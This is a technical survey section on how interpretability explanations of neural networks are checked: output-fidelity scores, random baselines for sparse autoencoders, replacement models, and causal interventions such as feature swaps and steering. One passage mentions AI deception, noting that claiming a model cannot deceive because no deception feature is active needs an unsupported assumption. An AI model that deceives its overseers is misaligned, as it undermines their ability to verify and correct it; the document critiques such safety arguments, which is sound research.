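There would be more reason to trust all these methods if networks really computed with such features. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, distinguishes a weak claim from a strong one. The weak claim is that networks represent some or many of their features as directions, and the strong claim is that they represent all or nearly all of them this way. The essay treats the weak claim as well supported and the strong one as speculative.

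Experiments such as replacing Texas with California support the weak claim, since a meaningless direction would be unlikely to turn "Austin" into "Sacramento". The features that recur across seeds also carry most of the information the model needs for its predictions, which supports the claim too. Readable features alone are poor evidence, because Heap and colleagues, whose work Gerasimov and colleagues cite, obtained plausible descriptions from autoencoders trained on untrained networks with random weights.

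The essay's main argument against the strong claim is that a network can have knowledge that no direction represents. A chess program may move knights correctly by using many small heuristics, with no internal statement of the rule. Some directions may also play a role in the computation but have no meaning in terms of the input or output, like a loop counter in a computer program. A larger dictionary would not solve these problems, because in the limit it could devote one feature to each data point and so reconstruct everything without explaining anything.

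The author works on sparse autoencoders and does not think they need the strong claim to be useful. Paulo and Belrose similarly call the features a pragmatic decomposition instead of a list of what the model "truly" uses. A pragmatic decomposition is enough to explain a single output, because the explanation has to be right only about the directions it names, and interventions can test those. The strong claim is needed for arguments from absence, such as the argument that a model cannot deceive because its dictionary contains no active feature for deception. Such an argument also needs a dictionary in which no feature is missing or absorbed into another, and no existing method provides one.

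## Checking that the explanation reproduces the network's outputs

The most direct check on an explanation is to compute outputs from it and compare them with the network's. If the explanation comes with a surrogate, the analyst runs the surrogate on a set of test inputs. If it consists of features that can replace part of the network, as transcoders can replace MLPs, the analyst substitutes them for that part and runs the other layers as usual. Both methods give a fidelity score, whose meaning depends on which outputs are compared.

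### What the common scores leave out

Top-choice agreement is the share of inputs for which the explanation and the network rank the same class or next word highest. Suppose a network gives a photograph probabilities of 0.6 for "car", 0.3 for "truck" and 0.1 for "bus", and the explanation predicts 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Both rank "car" highest, so this counts as a full success, even though the network's probability for "truck" is six times what the explanation predicts.

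For sparse autoencoders the usual score is reconstruction error, which compares activations and not outputs. Kumar and Ahuja object that no clear rule leads from an error in the activations to an error in the prediction. Many researchers therefore put the reconstruction in place of the real activations and measure how much the model's loss rises. (The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, averaged over a text.) They often report the result as the loss recovered:

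(L_ablated − L_reconstructed) / (L_ablated − L_intact)

Here L_ablated is the loss when the layer's activations are removed. If the loss is 3.0 for the intact model, 3.3 with the reconstruction and 12 with the layer ablated, the loss recovered is 8.7/9, or 97%. Even with this score, the extra 0.3 of loss means that the probability of the correct token has typically fallen by about a quarter. Removing a whole layer does so much damage that even a mediocre reconstruction looks good by comparison. Kumar and Ahuja accept that the loss after substitution can rank two autoencoders, but they don't think it can show how faithful a single one is.

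### A linear surrogate and its two error measures

Kumar and Ahuja designed their own measure, SURF (short for Surrogate Faithfulness), for concept explanations of image classifiers. It starts from the classifier's last layer, which multiplies the activations h by a weight vector wᵢ for each class i. Apart from a constant, the score of the class is

yᵢ = h · wᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖ × ( h · wᵢ/‖wᵢ‖ )

The second form already looks like an explanation. The class has one concept, whose direction is wᵢ/‖wᵢ‖ and whose importance is the length ‖wᵢ‖. The surrogate allows K concepts per class instead of one:

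ŷᵢ = α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + … + α_K c_K

where c is the strength of a concept in the image and α its importance for class i. If "wheel" has strength 3 and importance 2, and "window" has strength 1 and importance 0.5, the predicted score for "car" is 6.5. The surrogate has no parameters to train.

SURF then reports two errors. The first is the average absolute difference between yᵢ and ŷᵢ over all images and classes. For the second, both sets of scores become probabilities q and q̂, and the error for one image is

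½ ( |q₁ − q̂₁| + |q₂ − q̂₂| + … )

This is the amount of probability that must move between classes to turn one prediction into the other, so it lies between 0 and 1. In the car and truck example, it is 0.3.

Checking an explanation requires both the error in the probabilities and the error in the scores. If a network gives one class a probability of 0.99, an explanation that gets this number right but scrambles all the other classes has a probability error of at most 0.01. The score error would reveal the scrambling, because every class counts equally toward it. But scores have no fixed scale, so a score error of 2 may be serious for one network and trivial for another. Adding the same constant to every score can also increase the score error without changing any probability.

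Measures of faithfulness need testing too, but nobody knows the correct score for an ordinary explanation. Kumar and Ahuja avoided this problem by using three explanations of a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that they had fine-tuned on 101 kinds of object. The first is the exact explanation described earlier, the second has the same directions but random importances, and the third has random directions as well. A sound measure should give the first a perfect score and the others progressively worse ones. They compared SURF with two older measures, which were introduced with the explanation methods ICE and ConceptSHAP. ICE's measure rebuilds the activations from the concepts and passes them through the network's last layer. ConceptSHAP's does the same with the trained million-parameter surrogate mentioned earlier.

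| Measure | Exact explanation | Random importances | Random directions and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF: probability error | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| SURF: error in scores | 0 | 2.70 | 3.17 |
| ICE's measure: top-choice agreement | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| ConceptSHAP's measure: top-choice agreement | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |

ICE's measure gives a perfect score to random importances because its surrogate never uses them. ConceptSHAP's measure ranks the explanations in reverse order. The exact explanation contains everything needed to reproduce the output, so the 9% must come from the surrogate or its training. In the last column, the trained network evidently compensates for meaningless concepts.

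SURF passes, but the check is easy for it. Its surrogate has the same form as the layer it explains, so the exact explanation always gets a perfect score. The check also compares only the extremes, so it provides little evidence about whether a difference between 0.2 and 0.4 matters.

### Seven methods compared

Kumar and Ahuja went on to apply SURF to seven methods for finding concepts, allowing each of them five concepts per class. These are the results for the same ResNet-50:

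| Method | How it finds concepts | Top-choice agreement | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | Singular value decomposition | 0.2% | 0.932 |
| ConceptSHAP | Optimises a completeness score | 6.3% | 0.882 |
| CRAFT | Repeated non-negative factorisation | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ICE | Non-negative factorisation | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| MCD | Subspaces instead of single directions | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| HU-MCD | As MCD, from segments of the image | 99.7% | 0.384 |
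| Sparse autoencoder | Dictionary shared by all classes | 99.2% | 0.195 |

CRAFT picks the network's top class nine times out of ten, but its probability error is about as large as that of a completely random explanation. ICE almost always picks the network's top class, but it assigns well over half of the probability to different classes than the network does. The sparse autoencoder, the best of the seven methods, still misassigns a fifth of the probability.

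The autoencoder also had the lowest error on two other classifiers. On one of them, a VGG11, its lead was small, with an error of 0.567 against 0.616 for ICE. ICE agreed with that network's top choice on 93.7% of images and the autoencoder on only 62.4%, so ICE would have ranked higher if the measure had been top-choice agreement. In predicting face attributes, MCD had a lower error in the scores than the autoencoder, 2.83 against 3.16. For a network that estimates age from a photograph, the autoencoder's predictions differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average, which is not small compared with the network's own error of 5.14 years.

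Kumar and Ahuja think most of the methods do badly because they look for a class's concepts only in images of that class. To predict the "car" score of a dog photograph, the surrogate needs the strength of the car concepts in that photograph, but the method never fitted those concepts to images of dogs. Some methods also rely on a remainder that has no interpretation, which the surrogate leaves out because nobody could show it to a user.

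Part of the gap between ICE and MCD may also come from the units of their importances. ICE takes its importances from the method of Kim and colleagues, so each one is a share between 0 and 1, and SURF multiplies by it as though it were a weight in the class score. For MCD, Kumar and Ahuja calculated the importances from the network's own weights. The comparison is fair by Kumar and Ahuja's own rule, since a reader of an ICE explanation has only those shares to go by. But a poor score may reflect the units, so it doesn't show that a method found the wrong concepts.

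The linear surrogate suits only the last layer, so the benchmark tests only that layer. An explanation could get a perfect score without explaining how the network recognises a wheel.

### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether good reconstruction of activations shows that a sparse autoencoder has found the network's features. They used artificial data with known features, which were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with 3,200 features of which about 20 could be active at once, to match the data. A true feature counted as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

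When all the artificial features were equally common, three of the four kinds of sparse autoencoder (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200, while TopK found 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues then made some features far more common than others, as they are in real models. All four kinds explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. The artificial features occur independently, unlike real ones, but TopK also did best on a separate benchmark with correlated features.

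Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with versions that could learn less. The first baseline has a frozen decoder, so every feature direction keeps its random starting value. The second has a frozen encoder, which fixes at random what each feature responds to. The third has a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. The table gives the results for BatchTopK autoencoders on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. "Probing" is the accuracy with which the single best feature identifies a concept such as the sentiment of a text, where guessing would give 0.5. "Editing" measures whether swapping feature values changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

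| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders. Their summary gives baseline scores of 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, against 0.72 on both for the trained autoencoder, but the two baseline scores come from different baselines. No single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on every metric. Their significance tests also support the conclusion less strongly than the summary does. Across 30 comparisons on two models, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on probing and in 20 on editing.

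The soft-frozen decoder is also not fully random, because training can move its directions a long way towards useful ones. If a useful direction t is perpendicular to a starting direction r, then 0.8r + 0.6t satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with t. Two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any starting direction, which rules out a perfect match but still allows a similarity of 0.6.

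The baselines with a frozen decoder still train the encoder, which learns when each feature should be active. It is therefore less surprising that another language model could use a short description of a feature to predict where it would be active almost as accurately for the soft-frozen version (88%) as for the fully trained one (90%). That score depends only on a feature's input side, which both versions learn. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

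The criticism of the scores still holds despite these objections. Korznikov and colleagues also substituted the reconstructions into the model and measured the loss. The soft-frozen version came close to fully trained ReLU autoencoders and sometimes beat them, so a good result on this test cannot show that the feature directions are the network's own. They present their work as a critique of evaluation, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new autoencoder and reporting the gap for each score. A score such as 0.72 for editing means little without the baselines. On a later layer of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.52.

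### Scores for replacement models

Replacement models make a more demanding test possible, because features replace many layers at once. Few researchers report the result of this test for language models. They more often report two scores, defined by Ameisen and colleagues, for the attribution graph of a single prompt. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens through features rather than error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output.

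The second score, completeness, is more lenient than the replacement score. Suppose every node in a graph gets 95% of its input from features or tokens and 5% from errors. Completeness is then 0.95 however long the graph is, but the replacement score is 0.95⁴, or 0.81, if the output is four steps from the tokens, and 0.60 if it is ten steps away. Draye and colleagues report values close to the four-step case for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, with about 0.95 for completeness, about 0.8 for replacement, and 70% to 80% of the variance explained. They tried to train for the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable, so they continue to minimise reconstruction error as a proxy.

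An attribution graph's replacement and completeness scores measure only how much influence bypasses the features, so two graphs can have the same replacement score even if the features in one describe the wrong mechanism. Neither score compares the output of the local replacement model behind the graph with the network's output, and the two outputs match regardless of which features the model uses.

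Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) ran the full test on the vision model CLIP in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with the names of the possible classes. It processes the image as a grid of patches plus one extra position, the class token, whose final value represents the whole image. The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders for all twelve MLPs, then replaced more and more of the MLPs with them. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly in three datasets.

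| MLPs replaced | CIFAR-100 | COCO | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.65 | 43.12 | 80.42 |
| All twelve, at the class token only | 61.74 | 43.36 | 80.86 |
| Last five, at every position | 62.08 | 43.10 | 80.44 |
| Last nine, at every position | 54.84 | 41.34 | 75.36 |
| All twelve, at every position | 51.12 | 39.12 | 68.90 |

The transcoders were trained on the original model's activations. In the replacement model, each one receives activations that already contain errors from earlier layers, so the errors compound. Replacing the MLPs only at the class token is much easier because every patch still goes through the original MLPs. When the MLPs were replaced at every token, separate transcoders for each layer did slightly better than cross-layer transcoders, scoring 53.89% on CIFAR-100 and 70.10% on ImageNet-100.

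These percentages measure how often the model is right, not how often it agrees with the original. A replacement that scores 62.08% where the original scores 61.65% must classify some images differently, and the two could disagree on many more images than the gap suggests, because gains and losses cancel out. Chatzoudis and colleagues describe such improvements as a success, which they are for a classifier, but in an explanation they are errors. A comparison of the probabilities themselves is available for one case, the replacement of the final MLP, where they diverged very little from the original's.

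The same experiments support Kumar and Ahuja's criticism of reconstruction error. One kind of transcoder explained 89% of the variance on COCO for each of two versions of CLIP, but replacing every MLP with a transcoder lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points in one version and 9 in the other.

For image generation, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, built local replacement models of FLUX.1, which turns random noise into a picture over several steps, using one stream of activations for the prompt and another for the image. Since these models also match the original by construction, the informative measure is the share of a feature's input that the graph attributes to other features. This share is 84% for targets in the text stream and 46% for targets in the image stream. For the image stream, another 30% comes from error nodes, 12% comes directly from the prompt and the initial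 noise, and the rest was lost when they simplified the graph. Transcoder errors account for only part of the 30%, which also includes influence that the procedure stopped tracing when it reached its limit on computation.

These figures aren't comparable with the replacement scores for language models. Each graph by Mazur and colleagues explains one internal feature at one step rather than the finished picture, and their transcoders cover 16 of the model's 57 blocks. So far, the evidence for explanations of image generators comes more from interventions than from reproduced outputs.

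### Failure on new kinds of input

All these scores come from inputs similar to those used to find the features. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, examined what happens on different inputs. They trained small language models on sequences of nested brackets of 20 types, such as "( [ ] { } )", and tested whether the models could choose the right closing bracket. To do this, the second layer has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. It compares a list of numbers for the current position (the query) with a similar list for each earlier position (the key).

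Friedman and colleagues simplified a network's queries and keys by keeping only the few directions in which they vary most, a common first step in interpreting a network. With only four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On patterns absent from the training data, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions, so anyone relying on it would have expected errors that the original doesn't make.

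This appears to happen because the strongest directions carry coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, which is usually enough to pick the right bracket in familiar sequences. Harder sequences require the exact depth, which the network represents more weakly. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows the effect in a small network that had learned one easy and one hard feature. The network still identified the easy feature perfectly with two directions kept, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until at least four were kept. The variance a feature explains is therefore a poor guide to how much the network depends on it.

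An explanation can also overstate how well the network performs. In another simplification, Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to the bracket with the highest score. The simplified model matched the original on both familiar and unfamiliar patterns. But on sequences nested more deeply than any in training, it did slightly better than the original, which was right about 75% of the time. The original spread some of its attention over other brackets, and the simplification removed that flaw.

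Friedman and colleagues also found gaps in models of computer code. Simplified versions of models trained on Java agreed with the originals less on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The largest gaps came where the model had to copy a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on such names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. More deeply nested Java produced no gap, possibly because the context in code written by people often makes it easy to predict which bracket is needed. These were small models, and the researchers simplified one component at a time. They expect that simplifying a whole circuit could make the divergence worse.

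Later results suggest that newer methods have the same weakness. The concepts in Kumar and Ahuja's benchmark fail on images of other classes. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial data and found that they missed nearly all the rare features, which hardly affect an average over common inputs. They also cite two 2025 studies, by Heindrich and colleagues and by Kantamneni and colleagues, as evidence that sparse autoencoders generalise poorly across tasks and settings.

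Friedman and colleagues note that fitting the explanation to more varied data should help in some cases, but a method that keeps whatever varies most will still drop a feature that varies little, even if the network needs it. The test set therefore has to include the kinds of input that the claim covers, and each kind should be scored separately. Testing on one unfamiliar kind isn't enough, because the simplification that attends to a single bracket passed on new patterns and failed only on more deeply nested brackets.

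## Checking that the features have the effects claimed for them

Agreement of outputs leaves open whether the network uses the features in an explanation. Only interventions on the network itself can settle that.

### From a claim to an intervention

In the Dallas example, the claim is that Claude 3.5 Haiku first identifies the state and then looks up its capital. Testing this claim takes five steps.

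1. Choose the feature. Here it is "Texas", at the layer and token where the attribution graph places it.
2. Choose the edit. One can remove the feature, add more of its direction (known as steering), or replace it with another feature, such as "California".
3. Choose the output to measure, such as the probabilities of "Austin" and "Sacramento".
4. Choose a control, usually the same edit applied to random features that match the chosen ones in number, layer and strength.
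5. Write down the prediction, make the edits, and compare the change with both the prediction and the control.

Removing the "Texas" feature should make "Austin" less likely, but so would almost any damage to the model. Replacing it with a "California" feature is a much more specific test, because the model should then answer "Sacramento". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the Anthropic study that introduced the example, reports that it did. This is hard to explain unless the later layers use the state to find the capital.

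One success on one prompt could still be a lucky choice. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) ran the same kind of swap thousands of times on Gemma 2 2B. They grouped the features in each attribution graph by concept (the city, the state and the capital), then suppressed the groups for one state and amplified those for another. They counted a swap as successful if the model's continuation contained the first token of the new answer. They did the same for three other kinds of question.

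| Question | Swaps tried | Success with labelled features | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a picture's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The random sets had the same number of features in the same layers. For the states, Birardi and Paulo also tried the features with the most influence in the graph, regardless of their labels, and only 4.2% of these swaps succeeded. The labels therefore carry information about the features' effects.

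The results are weaker evidence for the two-step claim. For each pair of states, Birardi and Paulo counted the best result from seven combinations of feature groups, and some combinations include the features for the capital itself. If the model writes "Sacramento" after the features for "Sacramento" are amplified, that doesn't show whether it normally identifies the state first. Testing that requires swapping only the state's features.

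### What to put in the feature's place

If a feature has direction v and strength f, setting its strength to f′ changes the activations by (f′ − f)v. The runs with and without this change should have the same remainder ε, the part of the activations that the features don't capture. If one run uses the original activations and the other an edited reconstruction, the difference between them includes the effect of losing ε. Adding the change to the original activations can avoid this. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee et al., 2026) instead uses the reconstruction in both runs, with and without the feature.

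The choice of f′ matters more. Suppose a feature for "plural subject" has a strength of 6 on plural sentences and 0 on singular ones, and half the sentences in the data are plural. The options for f′ on a plural sentence are as follows.

| Replacement value | f′ | Change in activations |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −6v |
| Average over the data | 3 | −3v |
| Value from a singular sentence | 0 | −6v |
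| Value from a random sentence | 0 or 6 | −6v or none |

The average is a value that never occurs. If all the sentences were plural, the average would be 6 and replacing the feature with it would do nothing. Leaving a constant feature unchanged can be an advantage. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, use averages over the prompts of a single task because these preserve the grammar and subject matter that the prompts share and erase only what differs between them. Zero is a natural value for sparse features, most of which are zero on most inputs, but not for a feature that is active throughout the task. Marks and colleagues use averages to score their circuits, and zero when their inputs are not paired with contrasting ones.

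A common objection is that such edits produce activation patterns that never occur on real inputs, so the network's response to them may reveal little about how it normally works. Taking the new value from a real input only partly answers this, because the value for "California" occurs on real prompts but may never occur together with all the other activations of a prompt about Dallas.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) state part of the objection as a theorem. If the observed activations don't vary in some direction, another function can agree with the network on all of them and still have any slope in that direction, so the observations can't determine what an edit there would do. In their tests, nearly the whole length of a typical steering edit lay outside the span of the observed activations. But each group had at most eleven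 prompts, whose activations can vary in only ten dimensions, so this doesn't show that the network's activations never vary in the edit's direction.

Anyone who has the network can make the edit and measure its effect, so the objection is about how to interpret the measurement. It is weaker for small edits. Guo and colleagues predicted the effects of steering from the network's gradient, which describes its response to tiny changes. When they added a feature in an amount equal to its highest observed strength, the prediction nearly always had the right sign. At five times that amount, the true effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features. Birardi and Paulo amplified the new features by a factor of 20 by default. Random features fail to produce the swaps under a similar search over amplification, so general damage can't explain them. However, the swaps show what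 the features can do at extreme strengths, not what they do at ordinary ones.

### Sparse feature circuits

Testing every feature separately would require a run of the network for each. Marks and colleagues approximate the effect on a measure m of changing an internal value from a to a′ by

effect ≈ ∇m · (a′ − a)

where ∇m is the gradient of m with respect to that value. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all features at once. It is too low in the earliest layers, so they average the gradient over ten points between the two values. They then keep the features whose average effect exceeds a threshold, and these form the circuit.

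On subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B, about 500 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 50,000 neurons were needed to account for half. These scores leave out the first third of each circuit, because early features respond to particular words and the test sentences used different ones. In the test of necessity, ablating a few nodes eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with all the remainders ε left in place, whereas thousands of neurons had to be ablated for the same effect.

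Another of their experiments also tests the features' labels. They trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could succeed by detecting gender. They found the circuit behind each classifier's decisions, interpreted its features, and ablated those they judged irrelevant to the profession, which were 55 of 67 in Pythia-70M and 43 of 46 in Gemma. The table gives the percentage of decisions that matched the person's profession and the percentage that matched their gender, on new data where the two are unrelated.

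| Features ablated | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 87.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 |
| Random | 61.8 | 87.5 | 67.3 | 82.3 |
| Judged irrelevant | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 |
| Judged irrelevant, then last layer retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 |

Since 50% is chance, the ablations removed nearly all the dependence on gender. The labels led to the right prediction for the set as a whole, though some individual labels may be wrong.

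Ablating randomly chosen features is a weak control, because a feature picked at random from a large dictionary is usually inactive and removing it changes nothing. A better control is to ablate other features that are active about as often and as strongly as the ones being tested. Hoang and colleagues did this for nine features that were active on nearly all prompts of a task in which Gemma 2 2B has to find a trigger word and give its label. Ablating all nine reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, whereas accuracy averaged 93.6% when they ablated each of 20 matched sets of nine features.

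### Comparison with supervised dictionaries

A poor result may mean that the autoencoder is bad or that no set of features would do better. To tell these apart, Makelov and colleagues used their knowledge of the task to build a dictionary of features for comparison. They used the sentences about Mary and John from *Interpretability in the Wild*, for which GPT-2 small tracks the name it should write, the repeated name, and which of them comes first. The supervised feature for "the answer is Mary" is the average activation over prompts with that answer minus the average over all prompts. They reconstruct a prompt's activations by adding three such features, one for each of these properties, to the overall average.

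They measured m, the log-probability of the right name minus that of the repeated one, which averages about 3.3 in the intact model. For sufficiency, they replaced the activations at one stage of the circuit with the reconstruction and divided the resulting m by its intact value. For necessity, they removed the reconstruction and left only the average and the remainder ε:

necessity = 1 − | m(average + ε) − m(average) | / | m(intact) − m(average) |

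If m were 0.3 with the average alone and 0.9 with the remainder added back, necessity would be 1 − 0.6/3.0 = 0.8. Adding back the remainder would restore a fifth of the lost performance.

One test of control is to change a single property and nothing else. To change the model's answer from Mary to John, researchers subtract the feature for Mary from its activations and add the feature for John. The edit succeeds if the model then outputs the same word as it does with activations from a prompt whose answer is John.

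No autoencoder feature is known in advance to mean "the answer is Mary", so a search algorithm chose at most two features to remove or add, whichever brought the activations closest to the target. A dictionary with one feature for each combination of names and order could pass this test by replacing everything at once, much like the "blue square" feature. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit replaced.

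The supervised dictionary did well on all three tests. Ordinary ReLU autoencoders trained on data from the task did well on sufficiency and necessity but were markedly worse at control, because they kept the information without separating it into usable parts. Autoencoders trained on general web text did worse on all three tests. Among the autoencoders, TopK autoencoders trained on the task did best at control. They had three active features per input, as the supervised dictionary did, and came close to its performance, especially when the algorithm could pick any active features. They did less well when the algorithm had to pick the features that best matched the names being swapped, so the most useful features for an edit were not always the ones with the right meaning.

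As a control, Makelov and colleagues also tried an autoencoder with a frozen decoder, which did much worse. However, the method needs a task that somebody already understands, and the standard is only as good as the properties chosen for it.

### Features that correlate with the output

Many researchers steer models using features whose strength rises and falls with some behaviour. Guo and colleagues tested this method on eleven tasks with four pairs of models and autoencoders, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that ranked first by a statistical score of importance hardly changed the probability. Ablating the one that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the results, so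 it doesn't show how common the problem is.

For the systematic comparison, they fitted a straight line to the relation between each feature's strength and the log-probability of the answer, and used its slope to predict the effect of an edit. The alternative prediction came from the gradient:

predicted effect = average of Δ · ∇F

where Δ is the edit and F the output. For ablations of single features, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the slope in 17% to 35%. The second range looks worse than guessing partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. The slope used only the feature's strength at the last token, so it predicted no effect for features that are active only earlier in the prompt. The sizes were wrong too. For steering, the typical effect according to the gradient was between 2.8% and 4.6% of what the slope predicted.

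Features in a language model are correlated, like the two inputs of the network that copies only the first, so the slope for each feature includes the effects of the others.

Correlation was also a poor guide to choosing features. Guo and colleagues tested 28 combinations of model and task. The candidate feature with the largest steering effect ranked first by gradient in 16 of them, by the statistical score in 3 and by the slope in 1. The gradient has an advantage in this comparison because it measures the response to a very small version of the same edit. It also requires only one backward pass per prompt, so there is little reason to rely on correlation when one has the model's weights.

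### Features that match but do nothing

Even a direction that almost perfectly matches a true feature may have no effect when ablated. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a small network that compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal then trained a TopK autoencoder on the network's activations and paired each true feature with the closest learned one. All 22 had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, a common criterion for success. But two of the matches, both with similarities above 0.999, were never active when the true feature was present, so ablating them had no effect.

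This happened because the network saved space by storing some features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, and the autoencoder learned one direction for each pair. Since strengths can't be negative, the learned feature was active for only one member of the pair. The criterion ignored the sign of the similarity, so it counted both as found. When Bal steered with the learned feature in the negative direction, the output for the member that didn't activate it rose 200 to 300 times as much as the other outputs changed on average. Steering alone would have suggested that the feature worked, because steering shows whether a feature's direction can change the output. Ablation alone would have suggested that it was useless, because ablation only shows whether a feature contributes on a given input.

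The abstract gives a much higher failure rate, 77%, for a deliberately degraded autoencoder. That is 17 of all 22 pairs, and Bal names only one of the 17 as having met the criterion. In a more carefully controlled rerun, 18 features met the criterion and 3 of them were inactive, again because of opposite pairs. A criterion that accounted for sign would have rejected all 3. In GPT-2 small, where the true features are unknown, Bal used 83 concepts and a looser criterion of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match, too few to estimate a rate, and one of those matches was inactive.

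### The same feature in different contexts

A label such as "promotes the word France" implies that the feature does the same thing wherever it is active. Hoang and colleagues tested this with three kinds of autoencoder on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. They ablated each feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the score of every word in the vocabulary changed. The changes from each ablation form a vector, and if a feature has a stable effect, its vectors should point in nearly the same direction.

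The features' effects almost never had a single shared direction. One group of features came from tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt or applying a made-up rule. Of the 239 cases in this group, 3 had a single shared direction, 3 had effects confined to a few directions, 74 had diffuse effects, and 159 fitted none of the patterns that the method looks for. The other group came from a test in which swapping features changes the country that the model associates with a city. Of the 10,632 features with enough data, 25 had a single shared direction. Effects confined to a few directions were more common in this group, at 14% to 36% depending on the autoencoder.

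This measure can miss a regular effect. A feature that helps the model copy a word, for example, should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so the two directions will differ even though the feature's role is the same. Measuring the score of whichever word the model should copy might show a consistent effect. The measure can also understate the consistency of features like "France", because it counts changes in the scores of thousands of irrelevant words. The results therefore don't establish that most features act erratically, but they do show that a fixed list of promoted words is rarely an adequate description of what a feature does, and that an effect measured on one prompt may not carry over to the next.

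### Adding up the effects of several features

Explanations often list several features with a contribution for each, which suggests that the contributions can be added together. Suppose feature A alone raises a word's score by 2, feature B alone raises it by 3, and both together raise it by 3. An additive explanation predicts an increase of 5 for the pair, which is 2 too high.

It is also wrong about what happens when one feature is removed. With both present, the additive explanation predicts that removing A will cost 2, but it costs nothing, because B is enough by itself. Removing B costs 1 instead of 3. An analyst who measured only these ablations would make the opposite mistake and conclude that the two features together contribute 0 + 1 = 1. The correct description needs a term for the pair:

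score = 2A + 3B − 2AB

where A and B are 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not.

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured how much such terms matter in three language models with six tasks each. For every prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer, removed random subsets of them, fitted the best additive formula to the results, and measured the share of the variation it left unexplained. In the example, the four possible scores are 0, 2, 3 and 3, and the best additive formula gives 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. Its mean squared error is 0.25 and the variance of the scores is 1.5, so one sixth of the variation remains unexplained.

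In the real models, the typical unexplained share was much smaller, between 1.5% and 8.2% across the 18 combinations. The additive formula also ranked new subsets almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978, which rose to 0.996 when terms for pairs were added. When Ma and colleagues described the same part of the activations with randomly rotated directions, more remained unexplained in all 18 cases, which is some evidence that the learned features are better units than arbitrary directions. At earlier layers, which have more of the network's computation after them, the unexplained share was between 11% and 28% on the three tasks they studied in detail.

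Even with these results, someone who wants an additive explanation has to test features in combination. Measuring features one at a time can give the wrong coefficients, because the formula's coefficients are averages over many combinations of the other features. In the example, they are 1 for A and 2 for B, which match neither the separate effects of 2 and 3 nor the ablation effects of 0 and 1.

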